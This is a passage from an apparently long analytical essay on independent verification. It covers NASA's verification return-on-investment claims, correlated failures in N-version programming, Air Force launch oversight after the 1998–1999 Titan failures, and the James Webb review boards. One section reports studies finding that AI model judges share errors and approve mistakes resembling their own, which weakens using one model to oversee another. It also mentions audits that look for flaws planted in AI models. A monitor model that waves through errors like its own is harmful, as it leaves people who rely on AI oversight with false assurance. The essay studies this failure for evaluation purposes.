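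- Requirements issues: (490 + 304) × 200 = 158,800
- All issues, after weighting: 186,505
- Average weight: 186,505 ÷ 2,239 issues = 83.3
- Claimed benefit: 83.3 × $19 million = $1.58 billion

The essay gives the first product as 158,000, a small error that does not affect its argument. Requirements issues made up 35% of all the issues but 85% of the weighted total, so the total depends almost entirely on the figure of 200. That figure was high even by the standards of the field, since Neal and colleagues had cited a well-known estimate of 100 for the same comparison. In Page's own data from Goddard, an error found in operation cost only 7 to 10 times as much as one found during coding, although that comparison starts from a later phase.

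The more basic mistake is that 83.3 is not a return on anything NASA spent on verification. A return on investment compares savings with the cost of the investment:

Return = (savings − cost of verification) ÷ cost of verification

The average weight instead compares the cost of a late fix with that of an early fix. Converting it to dollars requires the cost of an early fix, which the calculation does not include.

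If an early fix cost $1,000 on average, avoiding 2,239 late fixes would save about 2,239 × $1,000 × 82.3, or $184 million. If an early fix cost $100, the saving would be $18 million, less than the verifiers' $19 million budget for the year. Multiplying 83.3 by $19 million gives the right saving only if fixing the issues early cost about as much as the verification budget, or roughly $8,500 each.

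The time periods do not match either. The $19 million was for one year, but the issues had accumulated over several, and those on the Shuttle could date back as far as 1993. If finding them all took ten years at the same budget, verification would have cost $190 million, more than even the $184 million saving.

The calculation also assumes that every issue the verifier found would otherwise have stayed hidden until the software was in operation. This is very unlikely, because the Shuttle's developer found about 81% of its own defects before releasing the software, and many issues turn out not to be defects.

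Suppose instead that the project's engineers would have caught each requirements issue one phase later, during design. Fixing it then would cost five times as much as fixing it immediately by NASA's weights, because the weight for design is 40 and 200 ÷ 40 = 5. The requirements issues would contribute 794 × 5 = 3,970 to the weighted total instead of 158,800. The same adjustment for the other phases lowers the overall ratio from 83 to less than 3, according to the essay.

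The answer is presumably somewhere in between, since some errors reach operation. If one in ten of the requirements issues would have reached operation and engineers would have caught the rest in design, the average weight for these issues would be 24.5. Nobody knows the real proportion, and the answer depends almost entirely on it.

### Other estimates and the current bill

Other estimates of the return are much lower than 83. A 2008 NASA study found values from 1.5 to 12 and could not identify a common method for calculating them, according to *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation* (Hunt, 2012), a consultant's presentation to NASA. Hunt also noted that most such analyses assume nobody would otherwise have found the defects until the software was in use.

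Hunt's break-even formula makes the same assumption. It also sets the basic cost of repairing a defect equal to the cost of writing one unit of code, without specifying the unit. Counting in thousands of lines instead of single lines makes each repair a thousand times more expensive, so verification can look either marginal or hugely profitable for the same program. Hunt's conclusion that verification was worth the cost may be true, but it cannot be established with this formula.

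The $19 million in the 2006 claim covered only staff, and a proper calculation of the return would have to include other costs too. In fiscal year 2013, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the verification program spent $25.2 million on verification itself and $12.3 million on facilities and program operations, for a total of $37.5 million. The facilities and operations spending included $3.4 million to run a building owned by West Virginia University's research corporation. NASA had no legal duty to pay for the building's upkeep, and the auditors estimated that the agency could free up as much as $9.7 million over four years to check more software.

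The program's public figures are mostly counts of problems found. In the mid-2000s its acting director, Bill Jackson, said it had found 248 flaws in six years that could have ended a mission, SpaceNews reported. In NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More*, a summary of fiscal year 2022, the program reported closing 26 high-priority risks that affected 15 projects. These figures show that the verifiers worked on serious problems, but the program's benefit is hard to estimate without knowing what the developers would have caught anyway.

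NASA's TDRS-K communications satellite went without independent verification, but its software fault doesn't show whether verification would have made a difference. In 2009 NASA identified the satellite's software as a candidate for independent verification but didn't have the money for it. After launch, the flight software let gyroscope noise interfere with orbit operations. The satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit, and controllers had to send up a correction. The verification program had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function, so it could have examined the code responsible, but the auditors did not claim that it would have found the fault. The project had also paid for extra checks by people technically independent of the developer, and they had missed it.

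## Why developers and verifiers miss the same defects

A verifier can be technically, managerially and financially independent, as IEEE defines those terms, and still make the same mistakes as the developer. Its engineers usually have similar training, read the same requirements and find the same parts of the problem difficult. The developer, the verifier and everyone else who checked the Shuttle's software missed the error that nearly prevented NASA's Intelsat rescue.

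Suppose a developer misses one defect in ten and a verifier misses one in two. If their misses are statistically independent, so that the verifier is no more likely to miss a defect because the developer missed it, one defect in twenty gets past both. If the verifier misses every defect the developer missed, one in ten gets past both, the same as with no verifier.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

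The best-known test of independence comes from research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system runs them all, typically taking the majority answer. Avizienis (1990), the technique's leading advocate, describes rules in *Software Fault Tolerance* that keep the teams apart and require them to work differently, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

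*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding when to launch a missile, all from the same specification. The students tested their own programs, and each program then had to pass tests on 200 typical inputs. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use.

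The programs were fairly reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. When three programs vote, the system fails if at least two of them fail on the same input. If failures were independent, an average trio would fail on about 1.5 inputs in a million (3 × 0.0007²). The actual average was about 40, so voting still helped a lot, but much less than it would have if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence, though only for this particular program.

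Avizienis of UCLA and three former students objected that the experiment was a class project with poor development methods, and that UCLA's studies had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that those studies had never tested independence. Voting breaks down when programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. Many of the coincident failures among the 27 programs came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code.

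Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but a later NASA-led study supports them. It also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, using 20 programs and development methods close to UCLA's, and its research group included one of the critics. The effect seems to have been smaller, though. On average, a trio of programs failed on about 200 inputs per million, compared with roughly 110 expected under independence.

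All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

These experiments compared programmers with each other, but verifiers seem to miss the same defects. In a study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson argue that people who design tests will probably overlook the same cases that programmers commonly overlook.

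### Defects that are hard for everyone

Two statistical models explain how people who never communicate can still produce programs that fail on the same inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews both. The first, by Eckhardt and Lee, starts from the observation that some inputs are harder to handle than others. For flight-control software, a landing in turbulent wind shear is presumably harder than level flight in calm air. If one program fails on an unknown input, that input was probably hard, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Failures would be independent only if every input were equally hard.

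Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods and so may find different inputs hard. The correlation can then be weaker, or even negative if each team tends to do well on the inputs the other finds hard.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this reasoning to the search for defects in a single program. Let *a* be the probability that the developer misses a particular defect, and *b* the probability that the verifier misses it. Both vary from defect to defect. If the two search separately, then for a randomly chosen defect:

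P(both miss) = average of *a* × average of *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance measures whether *a* and *b* rise and fall together. It is the average, over all defects, of *a*'s deviation from its mean multiplied by *b*'s deviation from its mean. It is positive if the defects that are hard for the developer also tend to be hard for the verifier.

In a hypothetical program with 1,000 defects, half are easy to find and half are hard. The developer catches all the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. The verifier catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

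| Defects | Number | Developer misses | Verifier misses | Both miss | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Hard | 500 | 20% | 90% | 18% | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 9% | 90 |

If developers and verifiers missed defects independently, 10% × 50% = 5% of the defects, or 50, would remain. But *a* is 0.1 below its average for easy defects and 0.1 above it for hard ones, while *b* is 0.4 below and 0.4 above. The covariance is therefore 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which adds 40 defects and brings the total to 90.

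The developer alone would have left 100. The verifier found 500 defects, but only ten of them were new.

Now suppose the verifier instead catches 90% of the hard defects and only 10% of the easy ones. It still finds 500, but the covariance is now −0.04 and only ten defects remain. A buyer who looked only at the number of findings could not tell these two verifiers apart.

### Estimating how many defects remain

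In a real program, nobody knows the true number of defects. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. It requires the developer and verifier to search the same version separately, before anyone fixes the defects either has found.

In the example with 90 defects left, the developer finds 900, the verifier finds 500, and 490 are on both lists. The developer has therefore found 98% of the verifier's defects. If those 500 are a fair sample of all the defects, the developer's 900 must be about 98% of the total:

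- Estimated total: 900 × 500 ÷ 490 = 918
- Found by at least one of them: 900 + 500 − 490 = 910
- Estimated remainder: 8

The true remainder is 90. The estimate is wrong because 450 of the 500 defects the verifier found are easy ones, which the developer always catches. A large overlap can mean that few defects are left or that both searchers are good at finding the same ones, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

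Defect seeding avoids this problem. Someone plants known defects in the program, and the share of them that the verifier finds estimates the share of real defects it finds. This estimate doesn't use the developer's results, so it doesn't matter whether the developer and verifier have the same weaknesses. If half the planted defects are easy to find and half are hard, the verifier finds 50% of them, and 500 ÷ 0.5 gives the correct total of 1,000.

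The planted defects have to be as hard to find as the real ones, though, and people probably tend to plant the kinds they can easily think of. If all the planted defects were easy, the verifier would find 90% of them, and the estimated total would be 500 ÷ 0.9, or about 556, which is fewer than the developer has already found. Planting copies of real defects from earlier projects would help, but those include only defects that somebody found. Tests in which auditors look for flaws planted in AI models have the same weakness.

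### Correlated errors among AI models

Language models have made it easy to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this again. Developers also use one model to check another's output. Both practices work best if different models make different mistakes.

The evidence so far is discouraging because different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike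 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, although this study also relied on multiple-choice questions.

A model that grades answers without an answer key tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

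Adding more judges helps less than it appears to. A standard formula converts *n* judges, whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

Effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli included questions on which people disagree and counted the majority view as correct. But on another test, in which the models chose the better of two responses, the nine were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges.

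Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. At an error rate of about 8%, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. A second model's approval is therefore weak evidence in the cases where the first model has made a mistake.

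Majority votes can do worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were right were often outvoted.

### What makes errors less alike

Having the verifier work for a different employer than the developer seems to do little by itself to keep them from missing the same defects. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading AI models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models, all from Google. A separate employer still protects the verifier from the developer's managers.

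There is better evidence for changing the method used to find faults. Littlewood and colleagues analyzed an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by running tests. Each program contained eight planted faults based on real signalling work. Most testers (94%) missed one fault that only 15% of the code readers missed, and most readers (81%) missed another that 28% of the testers missed. Littlewood and colleagues used these miss rates to calculate how many faults different pairs of people would leave behind.

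| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, and on the second it did better than independence would predict. The exact percentages mean little because the study used only 16 faults and student participants. But the result fits the theory that repeating one method does worse than independence would predict unless every defect is equally hard to find.

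A different method also has to be reasonably good. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 judges, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. A new kind of checker may also make the same errors as the old one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different type of AI judge, possibly because the grading instructions left some conventions unstated, which would have misled both.

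Shared documents can have the same effect on people. In one UCLA study, programmers worked from a 64-page specification that spelled out the algorithms. Avizienis and colleagues noticed that when the specification presented an algorithm as a figure, programmers generally just followed the figure from top to bottom. A verifier who starts from the developer's design could easily follow the developer's reasoning in the same way.

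If a specification is wrong, checking the work against it will not reveal the error, even if the checks are fully independent. This was the case with the fuel-tank alarm, which was set for an older, stronger tank. To catch this kind of error, a verifier needs information that did not come from the developer.

However, keeping the verifier away from the developer can make such errors harder to find. Boeing decided against using separately written software versions on its 777 airliner because this would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that it relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements.

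## Government engineers beside Air Force launch contractors

A verifier can work close to the contractor and still do its own analysis. On Air Force rocket launches, outside engineers work in the contractor's plants and at the launch site. They also build their own models of the rocket and compare the results with the contractor's. The Air Force cut back this kind of checking in the 1990s and restored it after three launches failed in less than nine months. This history allows a messy before-and-after comparison of launch results.

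Most of the outside engineers work for the Aerospace Corporation, a private nonprofit founded in 1960 on the recommendation of Congress and the Secretary of the Air Force. It makes no products and does not compete with industry for contracts. It first did this kind of work on Project Mercury, NASA's first human spaceflight program, after the rocket meant to carry the astronauts failed twice. By 2003 it had applied its process to more than 600 launches, according to congressional testimony by its vice president for launch operations (Johnson, 2003, *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson*).

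The Aerospace Corporation's offices are next to the Air Force's program offices, but its staff report to their own management. Air Force officers change jobs every few years, while the company's engineers can stay with a rocket for most of its development.

### One launch, step by step

Johnson testified that the main features of the process had not changed since 1960. This paragraph describes the process in the 2000s, when it had more layers.

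Verification starts at the requirements stage. Once manufacturing begins, resident engineers follow the work from the factory to the launch pad, and Aerospace staff review thousands of components, procedures and test reports. Someone has to show that a questionable part is fit to fly, so the reviewers do not have to prove that it would fail.

Specialists run their own models of the rocket to check the contractor's results. About 1,000 of them move between programs as needed, so their employer can maintain models and laboratories that no single program could afford.

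A separate review team starts reviewing each rocket about a year before launch. It looks for differences from rockets that have already flown, such as new parts, work done out of sequence, and test results unlike earlier ones. Crosslink, the Aerospace Corporation's magazine, described two examples in 2007. One motor's nozzle had fallen off a pallet before installation. The analysis that justified using it had ignored dynamic loads, and the manufacturer agreed to do more work. Another nozzle contained tapes from two suppliers, and their mechanical properties differed by up to a factor of two. Nobody had analyzed the effect, so the program replaced the motor.

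The team rates each remaining problem by its consequences and its probability, from about 1 in 1,000 for a low risk to 1 in 10 or more for a high one. A problem doesn't always stop the launch. One solid rocket motor had an elevated risk rating because its manufacturer could not trace the design back to a fully tested version, but the motor flew successfully.

The final decisions come in a fixed order, which Pawlikowski, in *Mission Assurance*, set out in 2008 as deputy director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that buys American spy satellites:

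1. Five or six months before launch, a review decides whether the rocket and launch site are ready for the satellite.
2. Shortly before the flight readiness review, Aerospace's engineers and the separate review team each brief the company's president. The company also sends the Air Force a letter confirming that the rocket is ready, a practice that began in the late 1970s.
3. One to two weeks before launch, the commander of the Space and Missile Systems Center, which buys the Air Force's rockets and satellites, hears from everyone involved and certifies the rocket for flight.
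4. A last review, usually the day before launch, confirms that the launch site and crews are ready.
5. After the flight, Aerospace analyzes telemetry that it has collected and processed independently, and uses the results in checking the next rocket.

The Aerospace Corporation can advise against a launch but cannot forbid one. The arrangement depends on access to the contractor's plants, people and proprietary data, which the government has to secure by contract.

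### The case for doing less

The Aerospace Corporation's *January 2015 Orbiter* (2015), a newsletter for its retirees, acknowledged that the company's assessment could look redundant because much of it overlaps with work done by the contractor and the Air Force.

This objection became policy in the 1990s, as defense budgets fell after the Cold War. "Acquisition reform" was an effort to buy military equipment more cheaply and more as a commercial customer would. Its supporters expected a growing commercial satellite business to share the cost of developing rockets and to lower prices by increasing production. The rockets were also familiar, since most of their technology was about 30 years old. It seemed reasonable to let contractors decide how to achieve the results they were responsible for.

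Under a policy called Total System Performance Responsibility, the government handed much of its engineering role to contractors and replaced "oversight" with "insight". In 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry told the services to prefer commercial and performance standards to detailed military specifications. The Space and Missile Systems Center largely eliminated its independent prelaunch reviews in the mid-1990s, although the National Reconnaissance Office kept its own. *Assured Access* (Spires 2021), a history published by the Air Force's university press, reports that the service's in-house launch support fell by nearly 66% in five years. Lockheed Martin also cut the engineering and quality staff for its Titan IV rocket.

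The Air Force itself made another change in 1990, when it began moving responsibility for launches from the command that developed its equipment to Air Force Space Command, which wanted launching to become a routine military operation. Eleazer writes in *Launch failures*, an opinion article very critical of this change, that one commander wanted a launch site that a history major could run.

At first the savings did not seem to make launches less reliable. In the five years from August 1993, the Titan IV had 17 successful launches in a row, the Atlas II flew 34 times without a failure, and the Delta II failed once in 37 flights.

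### A damaged wire and a taped connector

On August 12, 1998, a Titan IVA carrying an NRO satellite broke up 41 seconds into its flight from Cape Canaveral, a loss of more than $1 billion. An Air Force accident board concluded that the cause was most likely damaged insulation on a wire in the rocket's power supply. Inspections and tests before launch had missed the damage. According to Space Daily's *Titan Accident Report Released* (1999), the exposed wire shorted intermittently as vibration increased, briefly cutting power to the guidance computer. When the power returned, the computer had lost track of which way the rocket was pointing. It commanded a sharp turn, and the air pressure tore the rocket apart.

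On April 9, 1999, a Titan IVB lifted off with a satellite designed to detect missile launches. About six and a half hours later, the two stages of its Boeing-built upper stage failed to separate completely because one electrical connector still held them together like a hinge. Technicians had wrapped the connector in thermal insulation and tape, which disabled the springs that should have pushed it apart, and it was slightly misaligned. The second stage fired anyway and left the satellite in a useless orbit.

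The technicians had followed their instructions, which matched the engineering drawing. Energy Daily's *Sticky Tape Downed Titan 4* (1999) reported that the accident board traced the mistake to 1978 design documents that omitted how the connector had to separate. The satellite alone cost $250 million, and Aviation Week's *Titan Mission Probe Eyes IUS Separation Problem* put the total loss at $682 million.

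Three weeks later, a software error left a Milstar communications satellite in the wrong orbit. The three failures cost nearly $3 billion.

Acquisition reform explains the first accident better than the second. A more careful inspection might have found the damaged wire in the first. The second involved a connector designed more than a decade before the reforms, so the stricter checks of the 1980s had missed the design error too. Checking the assembly against the drawing would not have revealed the error, because the drawing was wrong.

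There were warnings, though. Eleazer writes that the first rocket to fail had a long history of wiring problems. Photographs taken before the second failed launch showed the taped connector, and telemetry from earlier flights showed milder cases of the same fault. Eleazer blames pressure to launch four Titan IVs in less than a year, of which only the first succeeded. Comparing each flight's telemetry with that of earlier flights was part of Aerospace's job, although warnings are easier to recognize after an accident.

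### The Broad Area Review

President Clinton ordered a report on the failures, and the Air Force set up the Broad Area Review under retired General Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff. The panel worked from May to November 1999. It also considered two failures of the Delta III, a new commercial rocket from Boeing.

The panel attributed the Titan IV and Delta III failures to poor engineering and factory workmanship. It put much of the blame on a "going out of business" attitude that officials and contractors had adopted too early. The Air Force was about to replace its older rockets with the Delta IV and Atlas V, so managers had been saving small amounts by cutting engineers and quality staff. But the remaining launches of the older rockets, with their payloads, were a $20 billion effort.

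The panel also found that responsibility for getting a satellite into orbit was split among several parts of the Air Force and industry. No single organization followed a rocket from design to delivery of the satellite. As chief of staff in 1990, Welch himself had approved the phased transfer of launches to Space Command, while the contracts and much of the engineering stayed elsewhere.

The panel made 19 recommendations, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999). The main ones were to:

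- make the Space and Missile Systems Center responsible for everything up to the certification of a rocket and satellite for launch
- reverse the cuts in engineering support and put more technical staff in contractors' plants and at launch sites
- track whether contractors had actually corrected the causes of failures
- restore formal risk management and analyze every flight afterwards
- increase government oversight of the new Delta IV and Atlas V.

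Three follow-up reviews took place through 2003. Pawlikowski describes the whole series as a call to return to earlier methods. In 2001 the Space and Missile Systems Center brought back its independent reviews, this time with a permanent team, an annual budget and more direct communication with the center's leaders. The teams of the 1980s had disbanded after each mission and often reported so late that fixing a problem was expensive.

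The Defense Science Board/Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), a broader inquiry, found similar trouble in satellite programs. It concluded that cost had replaced mission success as managers' main concern. At the Space and Missile Systems Center, authorized posts for engineering and management officers had fallen from 1,428 in 1992 to 856, while those for lieutenants had risen from 76 to 315. The task force also found that some government and contractor staff had recognized problems but had not told senior officials, because they believed nobody wanted to know.

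The task force used a simple example to argue that spending more on reliability could pay for itself. Suppose the government buys 20 launches at $500 million each:

- At 90% reliability, two launches fail.
- At 95% reliability, one launch fails, which saves $500 million.
- Spending an extra $25 million on each launch costs 20 × $25 million = $500 million, so the government breaks even and has one more satellite in orbit.

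The arithmetic is right, but the task force gave no evidence for the example's assumption that $25 million per launch would halve the failure rate. The task force's members included the Aerospace Corporation's chief executive and one of its senior vice presidents, and it recommended making full use of organizations like theirs.

### Did the checks produce the successes?

By Spires's count, the older rockets flew 109 times after 1999 without a failure, with 68 launches of the Delta II, 26 of the Atlas II, 11 of the Titan IV and four of the Titan II. Spires treats this as evidence that the Broad Area Review's recommendations worked. Johnson went further and told Congress that all the successes since the failures were due to teamwork among Aerospace, the Air Force and the contractors.

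The run of 109 successful launches probably wasn't just luck. The Broad Area Review counted 12 failures in 200 launches over 12 years, or 6%. At that rate, 109 launches in a row would succeed only about 0.1% of the time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the 2003 loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia, put the usual failure rate for rockets at 2% to 5%. At 2%, a run of 109 successes would happen about 11% of the time.

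The Delta II's record makes it harder to credit the restored checks. Its last flight, in 2018, was its hundredth success in a row. Of those flights, 68 were in the new century and 32 came earlier, when checking was at its weakest. Many of the later flights carried NASA satellites rather than military ones. Without the Delta II, the run of successes falls to 41 launches, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time if the failure rate were 6%.

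The evidence that the cuts caused the failures has a similar weakness. The review counted five failures in 25 launches over ten months. At a 6% failure rate, the chance of five or more failures is about 1.5%. But two of the five were the first two flights of the Delta III, and new rockets often fail. Without those flights, there were three failures in 23 launches, and the chance of three or more is about 16%. Both figures make the failures look more unusual than they were, because people chose the period after seeing the failures.

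The strict checks of earlier decades had not prevented failures either. Three Atlas rockets failed in 1980 and 1981, and two Titan 34Ds in 1985 and 1986. Eleazer, who strongly favors government checking, attributes one of the Atlas failures to a repair error that a simple inspection would have revealed, but the program office was too busy with other matters to ask for one.

Commercial launches offer some evidence in favor of government involvement. General Dynamics, which had promoted the benefits of less government involvement, lost three commercial Atlas rockets between 1991 and 1993. In 1990 a commercial Titan III failed to release its satellite because of a wiring mistake, which Eleazer thinks a government inspector would almost certainly have spotted. That seems likely for such a simple mistake, but military Titans also flew with bad wiring.

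Contractors changed their own practices at the same time. After the failures, Lockheed Martin's review panel criticized an excessive emphasis on cutting costs (Los Angeles Times, 1999), and Boeing (1999) promised to strengthen its systems engineering. These reforms would have helped on every launch, including those the Air Force did not check.

The new rockets may also have been better. Spires credits the Delta IV and Atlas V with a 100% success rate, although the first Delta IV Heavy in 2004 and an Atlas V in 2007 left their payloads in lower orbits than planned. But the quality of the new rockets would not explain the record of the older ones.

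Individual cases are more convincing than the totals. On one rocket, reviewers looking at assembly photographs noticed that a bundle of wires might be rubbing against the structure. They knew chafed wiring had been implicated in an earlier failure, and the contractor added spacers and extra protection. In another case, an engine bearing had already failed several test firings, and Aerospace's contribution was to trace the probable cause to a change to a weaker material. The Air Force screened its other engines for the same problem.

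Both accounts come from organizations that did or paid for the checking. The restored checks probably prevented some losses, but nobody can say, even from the launch record, how many of these faults would have caused a failure.

The cost is also unclear. Congress's audit office, GAO (2004), listed several reasons why the Delta IV and Atlas V program had exceeded its estimate of $18.8 billion, including the weak commercial market, heavier satellites and extra mission assurance. Mission assurance is engineering work, separate from building the rocket, to confirm that a launch will succeed. Some of the extra money went to the contractors. Under a later contract, the government paid a fixed price for each launch and separately covered the cost of the engineers, facilities and data sharing that the checks relied on. In 2011 GAO recommended that the Defense Department assess its mission assurance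 activities.

### Falcon and Vulcan

The Space Force, which took over military launches from the Air Force, now decides how deeply to check each part of a commercial rocket. Its main tool is the Launch Verification Matrix, a list of tasks that Aerospace drew up in response to the Broad Area Review. The matrix contains about 500 tasks for validating a rocket's design and about 200 that recur for each launch, according to *LVM Confidence Factor*, a presentation by an Aerospace chief engineer (Conley, 2024). Each task has a depth from 0 to 5.

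| Depth | What Aerospace does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Carries out a complete independent analysis with its own models |
| 4 | Models and analyzes part of the problem independently |
| 3 | Does limited analysis, mostly using the contractor's assumptions |
| 2 | Reviews the contractor's models and analysis |
| 1 | Looks at a small part of the contractor's analysis |
| 0 | Suspends the task |

The most important difference may be between depths 4 and 3. If Aerospace calculates the loads on a rocket using the contractor's estimate of the wind, an error in that estimate can lead both to the same wrong answer.

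Certifying a new company's rocket can take years. The Aerospace Corporation (2018) worked with SpaceX for six years before the Falcon 9 launched a GPS satellite in December 2018. The Falcon 9 was the first rocket newly certified for the Air Force in 20 years.

Once a rocket is proven, the Space Force can reduce the recurring checks. An Aerospace engineer rates each task on six conditions: the contractor's design management, safety margins, process control, tools, flight experience and test results. Any rating below full confidence must include a description of the gap and what would close it. The chief engineers of Aerospace and the Space Force review the rating, and a control board must approve any change in the depth of the checks.

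By November 2024, the Falcon program had assessed 177 recurring tasks in this way. It reduced the depth of 115 and suspended four, together about two-thirds of the tasks. Conley says this helped the program handle a rapidly growing number of launches with limited resources, which is close to the reasoning of the 1990s. But the Space Force now has to justify each reduction separately, and the Falcon's frequent flights give it much more evidence than the Titan IV did.

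Aerospace recognized that shallower checks could miss a new problem affecting many rockets, and that its engineers could lose the skills needed for the hardest analyses. So it plans to periodically repeat some of the reduced tasks at greater depth. The Falcon program was still planning and introducing these repeat checks after making the reductions. Conley's claim that the system does not increase risk is therefore a prediction, and it may take many launches to test.

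The Vulcan, from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, is at an earlier stage. Conley said it would fly several missions with full checks before the Space Force considered reducing them. On the rocket's second certification flight, in October 2024, a solid rocket booster lost its nozzle, but the rocket still reached its planned orbit. The company blamed a manufacturing defect, and the Space Force certified the rocket in March 2025. In February 2026, another Vulcan had trouble with a solid booster during a Space Force launch but still delivered its satellites.

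Both flights were recorded as successes, as were the earlier flights on which the taped connector had almost failed to separate. Flight experience should therefore count toward lighter checks only after someone has examined how the hardware behaved. Conley's system does let the Space Force check more deeply after an adverse event.

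## NASA review boards and the James Webb Space Telescope

A NASA Standing Review Board sees a project only a few times over several years, mostly through presentations and documents, whereas the engineers who check Air Force launches see the hardware every day. The James Webb Space Telescope is a good test of what reviewers can learn NASA's way, because two special panels also examined it and Congress's auditors reported on it every year.

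### How a standing board works

Senior NASA officials appoint the board. For the largest projects, the agency's associate administrator, the head of the directorate that funds the project, and the director of the NASA center that manages it jointly approve the chair and members, who must be independent of the project.

Before each milestone review, the project sends the board its plans, requirements, designs, test results, list of risks, and cost and schedule data. Project staff then present their work and answer questions. The board gives its findings to the project, which responds, and NASA's senior managers hear from both. For a project as large as Webb, the board advises the associate administrator, who decides whether the project may enter the next phase.

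Reviewers can judge a schedule fairly well from documents. They can see, for example, that a plan has people working most weekends and leaves no spare time before shipment. They can learn about a faulty bolt from documents only if somebody has already noticed the fault and recorded it.

GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020) lists an earlier recommendation that NASA hold an independent review before it began assembling and testing Webb's main sections. The standing board could then judge whether the project was ready while the schedule still had some flexibility. NASA agreed and scheduled reviews for the spring of 2016.

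### The 2010 panel

Webb is an infrared telescope with a mirror 6.5 meters across and a sunshield the size of a tennis court. Both had to fold inside a rocket and unfold on the way to an orbit a million miles from Earth, where nobody could repair them. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center managed the project. The main contractor, Northrop Grumman, built the spacecraft and sunshield and assembled the observatory. NASA reimbursed the company's costs and paid a fee that depended on performance.

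Early estimates of the telescope's cost ranged from $1 billion to $3.5 billion, with a launch between 2007 and 2011. By 2009 the estimate was about $5 billion. In 2010 an independent panel chaired by John Casani, a veteran engineer from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, investigated the overruns. It concluded that the technical work was good and that the problems were in budgeting and program management. NASA had approved a budget that left out some costs the project already expected and included too little in reserves.

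Thomas Young, who chaired the next special panel, agreed. He called NASA's early cost estimating "incredibly poor" in the hearings published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2018). A panel that works from documents is well suited to finding this kind of error because the evidence is in the budget.

In 2011 NASA adopted a new plan, with a development cost of $8 billion and a launch in October 2018.

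### Three mistakes at Northrop Grumman

The new plan held until the contractor began joining the main sections and testing them. Three workmanship errors then caused long delays. The main accounts are the report by Young's board, which NASA (2018) published with its own replies, and *Written Statement by Wes Bush* (Bush, 2018), by Northrop Grumman's chief executive.

The first error damaged valves in the thrusters. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, told Congress that a technician had asked to use a particular cleaning solvent and that mission assurance staff had approved it. Nobody checked with the valves' manufacturer, and the solvent corroded some of the seals. Several years later, in May 2017, tests of the spacecraft revealed leaks. Eight of the 16 valves did not meet their specification, and the company removed and refurbished all of them.

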